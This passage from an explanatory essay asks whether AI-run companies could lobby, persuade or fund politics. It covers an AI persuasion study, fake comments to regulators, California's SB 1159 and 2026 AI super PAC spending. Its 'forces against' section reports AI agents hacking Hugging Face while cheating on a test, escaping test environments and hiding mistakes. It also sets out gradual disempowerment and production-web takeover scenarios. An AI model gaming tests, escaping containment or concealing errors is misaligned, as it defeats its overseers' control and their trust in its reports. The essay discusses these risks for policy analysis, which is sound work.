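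However, people can become attached to an AI system itself. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested online, some because they had come to think of the old model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had not organized the protest, which was aimed at the company.

The users were asking a company to keep selling them something, which is much easier than getting a legislature to change a law. Their success was also temporary, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But a company with such devoted users could ask them to lobby politicians, as Uber did with riders who were far less devoted.

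### How persuasive AI is

AI could also do the organizers' work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

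| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered within a second, in 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

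The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to an AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is a serious limitation in an election campaign that lasts for months. It matters less for a petition, since Uber needed its riders to care only for the minute it took to sign. The participants were also paid volunteers, and most customers would not spend 14 minutes discussing regulation with an app.

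Cheaper persuasion could lower the threshold for organizing users. If AI cut the cost in the model from $5 million to $500,000, 10,000 users with $50 each at stake would be enough. But cheaper persuasion would also help the firm's opponents. Tenants who pay $9 more a month because of short lets have rarely organized, partly because finding and informing them costs more than any one of them would pay. These tenants might gain more from cheaper organizing than a company that could already afford organizers. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about small charities and activists, but also warn that AI developers could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

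### Supporters who may not exist

A dishonest firm could invent supporters instead of persuading real people. In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, though most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He had used CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for contacting officials.

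According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the regulator's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails, and five replied. Two had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about them. These replies are evidence of false comments, but five are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were false. There is no proof that AI wrote the false comments, and CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign.

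The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any penalties on gas appliances, and Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the plan.

Fake comments to regulators are older than today's AI. In 2017 bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million comments in favour of repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes an account that regulators noticed because hundreds of thousands of the comments were suspiciously alike. AI can avoid this similarity by wording each comment differently.

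California responded with Senate Bill 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have rights under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. Its sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, told the Los Angeles Times that "AI is not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting" (*California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). People may still use AI to help with their own comments, provided they send no more than an ordinary person would.

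An AI-run company may escape the exclusion. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), still counts corporations and LLCs as persons under the public records law. So although an AI agent can't demand a document in its own right, an LLC that it manages apparently can. An official might object that the law now also excludes "other nonhuman entities", which can't mean every company but might include one that no human runs.

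The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) records objections from two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, that the bill would do little about fraud and would make it harder to take part in public decisions. Oakland Privacy also feared that officials would dismiss comments they disliked as machine-written.

### Whether an AI could spend money on politics

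Federal election rules mostly depend on which organization is spending, not on who inside it made the decision. Since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United* in 2010, companies have been able to spend unlimited sums on their own election advertisements, as long as they don't coordinate them with a candidate. They can also give to super PACs, but not directly to federal candidates. A company managed by an AI system probably has these same rights, although the AI system itself does not.

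The reasoning in *Citizens United* could support either side in a dispute about an AI-run company. The Court held that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking, which would protect advertisements an AI commissioned. But it also treated companies as associations of citizens, an odd description of a company with one corporate owner and no staff.

The rules on foreign money are harder to apply. Foreign nationals may not take part in a company's decisions about election spending, so a foreign-owned American company has to leave those decisions to citizens or permanent residents. An AI agent is neither a foreign national nor a citizen, so it is unclear whether the company could leave the decisions to software, especially if the foreign parent had written the software's instructions.

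Lobbying law has a more obvious gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to contact officials, and a company has to register when it employs or hires one. If a company's software wrote to every office in Congress, the company might have no lobbyist and so no duty to register, and the public might never learn about the lobbying.

The first version of SB 1159 would also have applied California's new definition of a person to the Political Reform Act, the state's law on campaign finance and lobbying, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). The version that became law leaves out that act.

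### What AI companies spent in 2026

AI companies and their investors have already spent heavily on elections, though not on behalf of AI-run firms. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation, drew its money from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival group, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First had raised when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

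Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and reported 41 winners out of 48, with two races still undecided. Many of its candidates had safe seats, so, as with Fairshake, its win rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved.

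Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

The two groups were arguing over how to regulate AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have human executives and employees, so this was not lobbying by AI-run firms. Employees can also restrain a company's politics, and an AI-run firm might have none. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI's staff strongly objected.

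Money is also more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Uber and the crypto exchanges often needed new laws, or at least promises not to enforce existing ones. An AI-run firm may need neither, because an ordinary LLC can already leave its daily decisions to software. Its supporters could succeed just by blocking new restrictions.

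### Choosing a state

Of the methods earlier firms used, choosing a jurisdiction is the one that would work best for AI-run firms. A new kind of company needs only one willing state, and software can fill in Wyoming's forms as easily as Delaware's. A company that consists of software and a bank account can also leave a state much faster than Standard Oil could move a refinery. But threatening to leave would give it little influence over the state, because few jobs would go with it.

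AI-run firms can still offer a state registration fees. Because software can set up companies in large numbers, those fees might grow quickly. A million companies paying Delaware's proposed fee of $1,000 a year would bring in $1 billion, about half of what the state now collects from companies. Delaware would then find it hard to tighten its rules, just as New Jersey found it hard when it depended on the trusts. But a friendly charter would mainly help with the rules on who may run a company, and the firms would still have to follow other states' laws on what they do.

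### The forces against

A swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to WHYY. AI companies have disclosed dozens of incidents in all, including some in which models escaped from test environments, hid mistakes or interfered with US government websites.

These incidents show that agents can coordinate towards a goal by means their developers never approved, which is some evidence that an AI-run firm might campaign without its owner's knowledge. But the agents were working on technical tests, not running companies, and breaking into a computer is a different task from changing a law.

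The incidents have also made legislators wary. Stephanie Hansen, a Delaware state senator, told WHYY that humanity doesn't "have a handle on this right now". According to TechRadar, James Comer, who wrote to Delaware's governor about the AIC, warned that federal legislation might follow if the answers did not satisfy him.

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll in November said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats winning in states such as Texas and Ohio after campaigning against data centres and the technology industry. How much AI contributed is hard to say, because voters had other reasons to turn against the president's party. None of these votes was about AI-run firms, but a politician who proposed new legal privileges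 for companies without human managers would face a suspicious public.

Unions have a more direct interest, because a company with no staff has no one for them to recruit. California's labour federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on the same day as SB 1159. The act stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Under this rule, Luna, which manages the San Francisco boutique, could not lawfully dismiss an attendant unless a human took part in the decision. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that California will also require employers to send written notice when AI causes mass layoffs.

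The unions lost the much larger fight over Proposition 22, when the companies outspent them ten to one. But Uber could point to drivers who wanted to remain contractors, whereas a company without workers would be asking voters to approve of job losses it had caused.

### Losing a reason to stay answerable

Some AI safety researchers worry about what would happen if such firms won anyway. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this need weakens as AI replaces people in these roles. Losing control in one area then makes it harder to keep control in another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence the governments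 that regulate them.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how this might happen among companies in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies replace their managers with software to keep up with competitors. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another, forming what he called a production web. Shareholders earn good returns, but boards and regulators can no longer tell whether the companies are doing harm. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, although nobody intended it.

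Changing the rules could speed this up. Suppose the law requires each AI-run firm to employ a human who understands and approves its large decisions, at a cost of $200,000 a year. A thousand such firms would save $200 million a year by getting the rule repealed, so a successful $50 million campaign would pay for itself in three months. Each firm would then have one fewer person who could explain its conduct to a court, refuse an order or warn a newspaper. The next rule might be easier to remove, because fewer people inside the firms would notice or object. A firm that can cheaply change the rules also has less reason to stay understandable than one that has to live with them.

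*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The reaction to AI in 2026 gives some reason to question that assumption. Voters and legislators noticed AI's effects early and began to restrict it, though the restrictions so far are modest.

### Humans still own and vote

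Humans would still own these firms, directly or through other companies. An owner who can replace the agent and take the profits has the power and a motive to stop it from wasting money on politics. But an owner has much less reason to stop political spending that raises profits. The sugar trust's shareholders had no reason to object when it raised its prices. Ownership protects people outside the firm only if the owner has to pay for harm to them, which is why the liability rules in Delaware and Argentina matter so much.

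People can also vote, and AI systems can't. Austin's voters rejected Uber's proposal even though the campaign for it was much better funded, and many candidates backed by the technology industry lost in 2026. Voters are less effective when they can't see a harm or trace its cause, as with the rise in rents from short lets. A legislature can also overrule them, as the Texas legislature later did to Austin's voters. Kulveit and colleagues' concern applies mainly to a later time, when governments might depend on AI-run firms for much of their revenue. No government is close to that, so the 2026 elections can't show whether the concern is justified.

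### Whether AI-run firms would rather comply

An AI-run firm may find it easier to obey existing rules. Uber fought fingerprint checks because they slowed the recruitment of drivers, and a firm without drivers would have no reason to. Software can read thousands of pages of regulations in minutes, which makes compliance cheaper, and Norm Ai's business depends on that. Developers can also train a model to respect the law.

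The tests with AI managers support both views. Claudius nearly made its illegal onion purchase because it didn't know the law, but the AI managers in the simulation fixed prices because they were told to put money first.

Even if most AI-run firms complied, the others might come to matter more because they could grow faster. If 95 of 100 equal-sized firms kept to the rules and grew by 10% a year, while the other five ignored or rewrote them and grew by 50%, the five would make up about 54% of the combined size of all 100 after ten years. Officials could keep the five firms' share below 10% by closing each of them after two years, but only if they could tell which firms to close.
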